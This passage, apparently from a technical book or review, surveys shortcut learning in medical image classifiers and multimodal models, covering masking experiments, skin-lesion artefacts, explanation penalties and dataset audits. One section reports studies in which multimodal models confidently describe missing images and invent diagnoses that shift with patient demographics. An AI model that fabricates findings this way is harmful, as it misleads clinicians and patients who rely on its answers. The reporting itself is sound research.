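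Researchers can also test a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 paper, uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of the image. If a detective can separate the positive cases from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can rule out only the shortcuts for which there is a detective. A cruder check, which doesn't require specifying the shortcuts in advance, is to hide the lungs and see whether the network can still make the diagnosis.

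## Diagnoses from images with the organ hidden

Hiding the lungs is one version of a general test in which researchers black out the part of an image a doctor would need. If a network can still separate ill patients from healthy ones, the rest of the image must carry information about the diagnosis. That information may be a scanner's imprint, a line of text, a real effect of the disease on another part of the body, or the shape of the blacked-out area.

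### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran this test on 93,203 frontal chest X-rays from a public dataset called PadChest. They chose five diagnoses: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung, and atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. Using lung outlines that another program had drawn, they prepared five versions of the images and trained separate networks on each:

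- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

Every version worked when the test images had the same masking as the training images. The AUROCs for fluid around the lung ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even with the whole rectangle missing, which removes much of the picture, the AUROC for pneumonia was 0.74. Some of this performance could come from facts about the patient that remain visible, but birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam don't account for all of it. A simple classifier given those three facts scored only 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia.

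The team then gave masked images to the networks trained on full images. For all five diagnoses, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. An earlier version of the paper, *Mask of truth* (2024), reports scores for fluid of 0.86 with the lungs hidden and 0.47 with only the lungs visible, the latter slightly worse than guessing. With the rectangle instead of the exact outline, the score was 0.91.

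There are other explanations for this, though it looks like strong evidence of a shortcut. Fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, where a tight outline may cut it off, so the strip that the rectangle restores could contain the disease itself. An enlarged heart is outside the lungs. The full-image networks' training data also contained nothing like a pair of lungs surrounded by black. Networks trained on such cut-outs scored at least 0.85 for fluid, so the cut-outs contain useful evidence, and the 0.47 shows only that the full-image networks could not use it in that form. The pneumonia result is harder to explain this way because pneumonia lies inside the lungs. As the researchers enlarged the mask, the AUROC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image.

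To find out whether a person could use the same evidence, Sourget and colleagues showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and he found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. He was the only reader, had practised on ten images, and found even some full images difficult because he did not know the direction of the X-ray beam. But if the masked images had contained obvious signs of disease, he would probably have found more than two.

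### What the shape of the mask reveals

The same team repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma by looking at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and at how much of the disc its central hollow takes up. In the table below, the first column of AUROCs comes from test images with the same masking as in training. The other columns come from full, unmasked images in other datasets:

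| Training images | Glaucoma, same masking | Glaucoma, other dataset | Fluid around the lung, other dataset | Pneumonia, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Organ hidden, outline | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Organ hidden, rectangle | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Organ only, outline | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Organ only, rectangle | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

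In the first column, the networks did best with the disc and close to chance without it, as one would hope. But when the researchers enlarged the mask on the glaucoma images only, so that those discs appeared bigger, the AUROC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement tested. These networks were therefore sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Enlarging the hole in the glaucoma images also helped the networks trained without the disc. The outline of a mask can thus reveal something about the organ it hides. A rectangular mask reduces this problem but does not remove it, because its size still depends on the organ.

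The networks trained on masked images had never received a full one, so their low scores on other datasets may be due to the missing mask as much as to a lost shortcut. Only the first row, for networks trained on full images, is a fair external test. The chest networks in that row did much worse on other datasets than on PadChest, which is consistent with a shortcut but, as with the pneumonia networks, does not identify one.

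Sourget and colleagues describe masking as a way to detect shortcut learning in the 2024 version of their paper, and more cautiously as a way to assess the risk of it in the 2025 version. They also used a saliency method that hides small patches of an image one at a time, and found that a pacemaker raised the score for an enlarged heart. The method also highlighted areas at the edges of the images that had no apparent relevance.

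### Mammograms without the breast

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images that contained view markers but no breast tissue. View markers are small printed labels, often present on mammograms, that show the side and angle of the image. The network's AUROC for cancer was 0.691 (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736) on exams from St. Louis in the United States and 0.542 on exams from the United Kingdom.

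Tsue and colleagues attribute the American result to the absence of markers. In the American test data, 2.7% of images without a marker showed cancer, compared with 1.2% of images with one. The British rates were almost equal. This may not be the whole explanation, because the published counts imply that predicting cancer only from whether a marker is present would give an AUROC of about 0.59 on individual American images. That is lower than 0.691, although the comparison is rough because the 0.691 applies to whole exams. The network may also have used the markers' wording or position.

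The researchers erased everything outside the breast before training their main cancer networks, and they do not report how a network would have performed with the markers left in. The result therefore also does not show that an ordinary mammography network relies on markers.

Erasing the markings was the first of three corrections. The second dealt with the difference between the countries: 31.4% of the British screening exams in the test set showed cancer, but only 0.9% of the American ones. The team therefore drew cancers and cancer-free exams equally from both sources during training. Finally, they dropped diagnostic exams, which investigate a symptom or a suspicious screening result and so have a much higher cancer rate. These are the AUROCs on screening exams as they added each correction:

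| Test exams | Markings erased | Sources also balanced | Diagnostic exams also dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| British | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Both pooled | 0.945 | 0.920 | 0.905 |

The pooled score fell while the separate scores rose. As in the pneumonia study, recognising the source had raised the network's first pooled score. Balancing the sources also reduced the AUROC gap between aligned cases (British cancers and American cancer-free exams) and misaligned ones from 0.367 to 0.092.

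The gains within each country are promising but uncertain, because the American test set had only 102 cancers and all the test exams came from the same two sources as the training exams. The third correction removed 42% of the cancer exams from the training data, and the AUROC on American diagnostic exams fell from 0.862 to 0.809. One shortcut remained because the team had too few American cancers from the older scanner to balance the two scanners. Exams from the newer scanner had a higher cancer rate and tended to get higher scores.

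### Medical questions without the image

Multimodal models accept images and text together and answer in words, so researchers can withhold the image altogether. Any remaining success must then come from the question, the answer options or what the model learned in training. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with multiple-choice cases from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the image. The table gives accuracy with the image and then without it:

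| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM, image needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with or without images.

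The JAMA result is not very troubling, because its questions describe the patient's history, which is real medical evidence, and clinicians judged most of the questions answerable from the text. The last column is more troubling, because guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored far below that because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the right response.

To find the clue, Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, so it had relied on the original set of options. With images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new wrong options were easier to rule out.

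Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and three newer models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5). Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. That figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 75% with images would keep two thirds of that accuracy if it guessed at random without them.

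In a separate test where no images were supplied, models still confidently described them more than 60% of the time. When the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Benchmark designers who use such instructions to find questions that don't need an image will therefore miss some of them.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the result from the network trained on view markers, this shows how much information a shortcut contains, but not how much other models use it.

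Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. That proportion overstates how many questions can be answered from the text alone, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. On the questions left in one microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is below chance. Deleting questions whose text points to the right answer leaves a higher proportion whose text points to a wrong one. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned benchmarks only to rank the models that took part in the cleaning.

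The text can also influence what a model invents. *Hearsay* (2026) found that when images were missing, three leading models' diagnoses varied with the patient's stated demographics. Claude sometimes noted in its explanation that there was no image but still filled in a diagnosis. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of cases. By August 2026, evaluators had run image-free tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but they used 500 unusually hard questions, so the rates from those tests would not apply to ordinary benchmarks.

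### Changing the image instead of withholding it

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. A doctor might suspect pneumonia from a cough and a fever, then change her mind after seeing the X-ray. Average accuracy can hide such changes. In *JMed48k* (2026), a study of Japanese licensing exams, removing the images changed whether the answer was right on 16.3% of questions in one comparison, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Images do help in some settings. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations from China, patients' pictures raised leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points.

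Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested image use more directly. They asked open-weight models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, then swapped in another patient's X-ray. If the new X-ray had the same label, the answer should stay the same, and if it had the opposite label, the answer should change. On 452 X-rays they also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding, or a region of equal size elsewhere, usually its mirror image. The table shows how many of each system's correct answers changed:

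| System | X-ray with same label | X-ray with opposite label | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the label changed. The swaps show that Qwen3-VL's answers partly followed the images, even though it kept 64% of its correct answers with no image.

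Hiding the marked region changed only a minority of correct answers for every system in the table, and very few for RAD-DINO, which receives no question text. The systems must often have used something else in the image, though not necessarily a shortcut, because disease can extend beyond the marked region. The systems were also only modestly accurate, scoring between 50% and 73% on 200 balanced cases, while two radiologists scored 86% and 82%.

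*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) used a more precise edit that removed only the lesion. When asked about the specific finding, nine models still reported it in 37.7% to 53.5% of cases. The original image is the control, and a model that relied on the lesion should have changed its answer.

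## Skin cancer: ink marks, rulers and coloured patches

Researchers can also leave a lesion alone and add something irrelevant beside it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, did this with gentian violet, the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They studied a melanoma-detecting network that had European approval as a medical device. It worked on dermoscopic images, which are close-up photographs that dermatologists take through a lit magnifying lens. The team tested it on 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out of the picture:

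| Images | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Benign moles called melanoma (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

When the benign moles were marked with ink, the network classified 54% of them as melanoma, up from 16%. The Jerusalem Post, in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026), reported 40% more false positives, but the increase was about 40 percentage points, which means the number of false positives more than tripled.

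The AUROC fell by less than 0.05. Ink raised the network's scores for both melanomas and moles, so most melanomas still ranked above most moles. But many moles crossed the threshold for an alarm, and each could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The AUROC would probably fall further in a clinic where doctors had inked only some of the lesions, because an inked mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

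The experiment shows that the network responded to ink, but it does not show why. The most likely reason is that dermatologists tend to mark the lesions that worry them, so ink predicted melanoma in the training images. The cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the images without ink. This may be because other features of the surrounding skin raised the scores too, or because the network did better when the lesion filled more of the frame.

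The same group later pasted scale bars, the small rulers that appear in many dermoscopic images, onto test images. According to the abstract in Physician's Weekly, four of the bars cut the network's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly identifies as benign, to between 0% and 43.9%. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly. Two of the bars also lowered the AUROC, which measures how well the network ranks melanomas above benign lesions, from 0.953 to as low as 0.520.

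### Coloured patches in a public dataset

Ink and rulers caused false alarms, but a shortcut in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a widely used public collection, could cause missed cancers. Many of the archive's benign lesions have a brightly coloured oval patch next to them. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) describe the patches as colour calibration charts. They downloaded 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images, and found patches in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and none of the malignant ones.

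A program that looked only for patches would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on these images, by the same calculation as for a scanner mark. Cancer appears in 19.5% of the images without a patch, compared with 11.5% of all the images, so a network can also learn to treat a missing patch as weak evidence of cancer.

Rulers are another shortcut in the archive. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, made a rough count and found some kind of ruler in 13% of the cancer images and 5% of the benign ones. They suggest that doctors often want a size reference once they have diagnosed a cancer.

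### Penalising the use of a patch

A developer who knows about the patches could discard the images that contain them, but this would throw away almost half of the benign cases. An explanation penalty keeps the images and changes the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced a version of it in 2017 called "right for the right reasons" (RRR). For each image, an expert supplies a mask m, in which mⱼ is 1 for every pixel j that the network should ignore and 0 for every other pixel. The loss for one image is then:

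total loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σⱼ ( mⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log pₖ )² + (β/2) · ‖w‖²

Here xⱼ is the value of pixel j, pₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network makes a prediction from the whole image, including the patch, and the ordinary loss measures its error.
2. The training program calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the log probabilities. This is the simplest kind of saliency map.
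3. It keeps only the part of the map under the mask, squares the values and adds them up.
4. It multiplies this sum by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, and adds it to the ordinary loss.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower the total. The last term of the formula favours small weights, which make the network's output change more smoothly.

The earlier example of underspecification shows why this can work. The expert's mask supplies information that the training labels lacked. Every predictor of the form Ŷ = (1 − t)C + U + tS fitted the training data perfectly, whatever its reliance t on the shortcut S. The derivative of Ŷ with respect to S is t, so a penalty of this kind adds λt² to the loss. If nothing else in the loss depends on t, even a very small λ makes t = 0 the best solution.

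Rieger and colleagues proposed a different measure of reliance in their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). It splits the signal in every layer of the network into a part β that comes from the patch and a part γ that comes from everything else. (This β is unrelated to the one in the RRR formula.) At the input, β contains only the patch's pixels and γ contains the rest. A layer that multiplies its input by weights does so separately for each part and divides its constant term between them in proportion to their size.

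Most networks also have ReLU steps, which replace negative numbers with zero. CDEP splits these as follows:

β after = ReLU(β before)

γ after = ReLU(β before + γ before) − ReLU(β before)

The two parts therefore always add up to the network's real signal. At the final layer, β is the patch's contribution to the score. The penalty is λ times the absolute difference between this contribution and a target the developer chooses. For a patch, the target is zero.

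A single ReLU shows how RRR and CDEP differ. Suppose the patch contributes +2 and the rest of the image −3. The total is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if a pixel changes slightly. The derivative is therefore zero, and RRR adds no penalty. CDEP assigns +2 to the patch and −2 to the rest, so it does add a penalty. This penalty is useful because the same +2 could change the result in another image where the rest contributes more.

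CDEP also needs fewer computing resources than RRR. RRR has to differentiate a quantity that is itself a derivative, which takes a lot of memory in a large network. CDEP calculates its scores as the signal passes forward through the network, and developers can apply it while retraining only the last few layers.

For the ISIC experiment, Rieger and colleagues created the masks with software rather than having dermatologists draw them. The software divided each image into segments and picked out those whose colour differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. This saves expert time, but the rule would need adjusting for darker skin, and it works only because the patches are so conspicuous. Similar penalties on chest X-rays have relied on boxes drawn by radiologists.

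### What a gain of 0.02 shows

Rieger and colleagues started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs and retrained its final layers on the ISIC images. They tested it on all the held-out images and on only those without patches. Two members of the team later gave results for the same task in a book chapter, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. These are the AUROCs from both publications, averaged over three runs:

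| Training | 2020, no patches | 2020, all images | 2021, no patches | 2021, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary, patched images dropped | 0.88 | 0.93 | not given | not given |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

On test images without patches, CDEP scored 0.02 higher than ordinary training in the 2020 results. The difference is larger than the variation between runs (standard deviation below 0.006), but it is weak evidence about the shortcut, because a network that relies on patches has little opportunity to go wrong on images that have none. The test mainly measures how much the network learned about the lesions. Ordinary training scored only 0.01 lower than training without the patched images, so the patches had barely interfered with that learning.

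The results on all images are also inconclusive. If half of the benign images have patches, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for cancers against patched benign images and cancers against unpatched ones. If so, the 2020 results imply that all four networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against the patched images. One of these networks was trained on data without patches, so it could not have learned that they indicate a benign lesion. The patched images may therefore be easy to classify for some other reason.

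The 2021 chapter makes the gain from CDEP harder to interpret. The score for ordinary training on images without patches is 0.06 higher than in the 2020 paper, and the chapter doesn't explain why. That increase is three times the gain from CDEP in either publication, so some unreported difference in the set-up apparently affected the score more than the CDEP penalty did.

RRR's low score may also be a poor measure of the method. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it on batches of 16 images with a very low learning rate, and they could not try a wide range of settings. They concluded that penalising gradients had made it harder for the network to learn relevant features, but poor tuning could have had the same effect.

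Their experiments with handwritten digits are more informative because the shortcut changed between training and testing. In one dataset, a grey square in a corner indicated the digit during training. Ordinary training reached 60.1% accuracy on the test images, while CDEP reached 97.2% and RRR 99.0%. In another dataset, each digit had its own colour during training, and the colours were inverted in the test images. Ordinary training and RRR both scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, and CDEP reached only 31.0%.

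A mask can separate a digit from a grey square but not from its own colour, so Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Similarly, in dermatology an expert can outline a patch or a ruler, but not the colour cast that a camera gives to the whole lesion.

The penalty also applied only to the shortcut the team had specified. Saliency maps showed that the CDEP network gave the patches less weight, but it and the ordinary network had both learned to associate rulers with cancer.

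### Putting patches on cancers

The archive has no images of a cancer with a coloured patch beside it, so Nauta and colleagues made some. They cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into the 492 malignant images in their test set. They then removed any image in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361. Because the lesion itself was unchanged, any change in the diagnosis came from the patch.

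They tested an ordinary network with the same design as the one Rieger and colleagues had used. Adding patches significantly increased the number of cancers it classified as benign. The earlier AUROCs did not cover this misaligned case, which could occur in practice if a clinic photographed every lesion with a calibration chart.

Nauta and colleagues also made the opposite edit, replacing the patches in benign images with artificial skin. They generated the skin with an inpainting network, which fills a gap in a picture with plausible content. Some of the original masks had not quite covered the patches, and the network might have used the remaining coloured rim to restore the patch, so the team enlarged the masks. To check whether the artificial skin itself changed the diagnosis, they also replaced random ovals of ordinary skin in images that had never contained a patch. The edits confirmed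 that the diagnostic network had partly based its benign diagnoses on the patches.

Nauta and colleagues also used this technique to replace all the patches in the training images with artificial skin, then trained the network again. According to the editorial *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis”*, this largely removed the shortcut. Unlike an explanation penalty, the method works with any network design and needs no λ. But somebody still has to know about the shortcut and locate it in every image, and the method suits a patch at the edge of the picture better than ink drawn across a lesion.

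More general attempts to remove bias from skin images have been less successful. Bissoto and colleagues had already found that networks could classify skin images with the lesion hidden. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila examined seven kinds of artefact, including rulers, ink and patches. They applied a leading method to stop networks learning spurious correlations, and concluded that debiasing methods were not yet ready to solve the problem. Removing one known patch is much easier than removing several overlapping artefacts, some of which may be hard to separate from the lesion.

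### Why gradient penalties are weak

RRR penalises the effect of a tiny change in the shortcut, but a real shortcut usually appears or disappears entirely. Let s be 0 when a patch is absent and 1 when it is present, and suppose the patch contributes 3s² − 2s³ to the network's score. The derivative is 6s − 6s², which is zero at both s = 0 and s = 1. The penalty is therefore zero on every training image, although adding a patch raises the score by 1.

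Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, identified this as a general weakness of gradient penalties. They trained a small network on points with two coordinates, the second of which was a shortcut. With RRR, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the shortcut near the training points but curved between them. It straightened only when they also smoothed the network strongly by increasing the penalty on large weights. They proved a version of this result for a simpler family of models than neural networks. Smoothing affects all features, so it can also weaken the network's response to real signs of disease.

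Their alternative is to change the masked pixels during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer:

total loss = ordinary loss + α · (largest loss when each masked pixel changes by at most κ)

α sets the weight of the second term, and κ limits the size of the changes. This is adversarial training restricted to the region that the expert has marked as irrelevant. General adversarial training has to keep its changes too small to see, because a larger change could destroy the evidence of disease. The masked region contains no such evidence, so changes there can be large enough to disguise a patch.

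Finding the exact worst change is too difficult, so Heo and colleagues tried several approximations. One averages the loss over random noise, another searches step by step for a damaging change, and a third calculates an upper bound on the loss across all allowed changes. They also combined the step-by-step search and the upper bound with RRR.

For the ISIC images, they used a small network and reported accuracy separately for three groups. The last column of this table averages the two groups without patches:

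| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Cancer | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| RRR | 99.0% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 98.9% | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Random noise | 97.8% | 62.3% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Search for worst change | 99.0% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Upper bound | 98.5% | 68.4% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Search plus RRR | 98.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

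Ordinary training did worst on benign lesions without a patch, as expected if the network treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. RRR and CDEP corrected many of these errors but missed far more cancers. Much of this seems to be because the networks classified lesions as cancer less readily, since the average for images without patches hardly changed. Only search plus RRR raised that average by more than one point, and it gained just over two. A clinic would not accept CDEP's additional missed cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms, since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

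Heo and colleagues emphasise accuracy on the worst group, which rose from 55.9% with ordinary training to 67.5% with search plus RRR. Worst-group accuracy is a reasonable measure of balance between the groups, but changing the alarm threshold can also improve it. The data included no cancers with patches, so the results do not show how the methods would perform on Nauta and colleagues' test. All the methods did well on benign images with patches. Heo and colleagues suggest that the scale of these images makes them easier to classify even without the patch, which fits the high AUROCs implied by the 2020 results.

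The new method had a much clearer advantage on images of digits with a decoy that gave the right answer in training but a wrong one in testing. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, CDEP 14.5%, RRR 72.5% and the search method 67.6%, but search plus RRR reached 96.9%. Heo and colleagues found that RRR weakened the response to the digit as well as the decoy, probably through excessive smoothing. The upper-bound method preserved the response to the digit but didn't fully suppress the decoy, and the combination overcame both problems. However, searching for damaging changes takes a lot of computation, and the upper-bound method is hard to apply to large networks.

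Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, found another weakness in deep networks. A convolutional network passes an image through many layers, each of which produces maps of where it has detected a feature. RRR could make the derivatives at the input look clean while the shortcut still showed up in the maps of deeper layers. Their method, TAP, penalises those maps directly:

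penalty = average over layers of Σ | resized mask × activation map |

The activation map adds up a layer's signals at each location. TAP widens the expert's mask slightly, because each location also receives information from neighbouring pixels, and then shrinks it to the size of the map. TAP needs no derivative of a derivative, so it is much faster than RRR. On one common network, training ran at 36.7 steps per second with TAP, 12.5 with RRR and 38.5 without a penalty.

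Zhang, Williams and Toni tested TAP on X-rays instead of skin images. They added the letters "ABC" to normal chest X-rays and "XYZ" to ones showing pneumonia, then swapped the letters in a second test set. They did something similar for five grades of arthritis on knee X-rays. On the chest images, RRR worked for some network designs, but a DenseNet-121 trained with it still relied on the letters. All three designs kept their performance after the swap when trained with TAP. On the knee images, networks trained with RRR remained sensitive to the letters, and those trained with TAP were much less sensitive.

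This is a proper misaligned test, but it was easier because the researchers had added the letters themselves and knew exactly where to put the masks. They also chose λ using validation images with swapped letters, which a hospital might not have. To reduce the need for manual masks, they trained a second network on a small set of clean images and marked the areas that were unimportant to its predictions. A clean set 1% the size of the training data was enough for the chest X-rays, but the approach was less reliable for the knees.

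These comparisons need some caution because each team's own method came out best. CDEP easily beat RRR in Rieger and colleagues' skin experiment, while RRR easily beat CDEP on Heo and colleagues' decoy digits. The results depend heavily on tuning and on the type of shortcut. A stronger argument against gradient penalties than any one of these rankings is that a derivative can be zero even when the network uses the shortcut.

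### Auditing the data before training

All of these remedies start with a known shortcut. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026) describes a way to search for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic network. The method, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

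Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. It is based on mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute A. In Nauta and colleagues' data, the uncertainty about whether a lesion is malignant is 0.515 bits. Knowing whether the image has a patch reduces it to 0.419 bits, a drop of about 19%. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories, so its scores are not directly comparable with this figure.

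Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. Drenkow and colleagues divide the dataset into parts, train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, then calculate the mutual information between the predicted and true values. If the disease affects how the image looks, they train separate networks for benign and malignant images. Otherwise a network might infer the attribute from the disease, which would make the attribute seem more detectable than it is.

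An attribute needs both properties to be a likely shortcut. These are the scores for the 25,331 training images in the ISIC 2019 dataset, after the removal of images with missing information:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
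| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

G-AUDIT flagged the year and the image's height and width. The height and width are surprising because the team had resized every image to the same size before the audit. The original size probably indicates the camera or clinic, which leaves other traces in the picture. Mathias Unberath, the senior researcher, told The Jerusalem Post that a network can learn to associate a cancer clinic's camera and rulers with cancer, and neither clue would help with a photograph from a patient's phone.

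The utility scores look small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much attributes with such scores could affect a diagnosis. They added an artificial mark that a network could always detect and varied how well the mark predicted cancer. They trained a network on these images, then reversed the relationship between the mark and the diagnosis in the test set. When the mark was about as useful as the year or image size, the AUROC fell by roughly 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since the relationship is unlikely to reverse completely in a real clinic and a real attribute may be harder to detect. The experiment also does not show that any particular network uses the year or image size.

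*Data AUDIT* (2023), the forerunner of G-AUDIT, used the same two scores. In tests with hundreds of trained networks, it reliably identified almost invisible artefacts. Both methods can therefore find shortcuts that a person viewing the images would miss.

Experts still have to decide whether a flagged attribute is a shortcut or real evidence. Age, for example, is relevant to the risk of skin cancer, so a network that inferred it from the skin would not necessarily be making a mistake. The audit can also score only recorded attributes. Those for ISIC 2019 did not include ink, rulers or patches, so the shortcuts already found in skin images could not appear in the results by name. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would automatically detect a case like chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, but someone would first have to record which X-rays contain a drain.

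## Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Several teams have recorded which chest X-rays contain a drain, so researchers can study this shortcut on real images without pasting drains in. In pneumothorax, air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Some collapses heal without treatment. For others, doctors insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and take more X-rays to see whether the lung is expanding again. These X-rays are still labelled "pneumothorax" if some air remains, so hospital archives contain many images that show both a collapse and a drain. The drain, a long, bright tube, is also easier to detect than the collapse, which may appear only as a faint line near the edge of the lung.

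How often a collapsed lung appears with a chest drain depends on local treatment practices. HETI's *Clinical Update 552* (2020), an Australian training bulletin, discusses a study in which about 85% of fairly large collapses needed only observation. A hospital that adopts this approach will see more collapsed lungs without drains, and a network that relies on drains to detect collapses will miss more of them.

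Patients without drains are also the ones who most need a diagnosis. A doctor who has inserted a drain already knows about the collapse, but an untreated collapse can cause the circulation and breathing to fail, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found that the average delay before a radiologist reported on an X-ray showing a collapsed lung was an hour and a half at a Munich hospital, although reading one takes a minute or two. A network could move urgent cases to the front of the queue, but if it recognised drains instead of collapses, it would mostly move up patients whom doctors had already treated.

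### Performance with and without a drain

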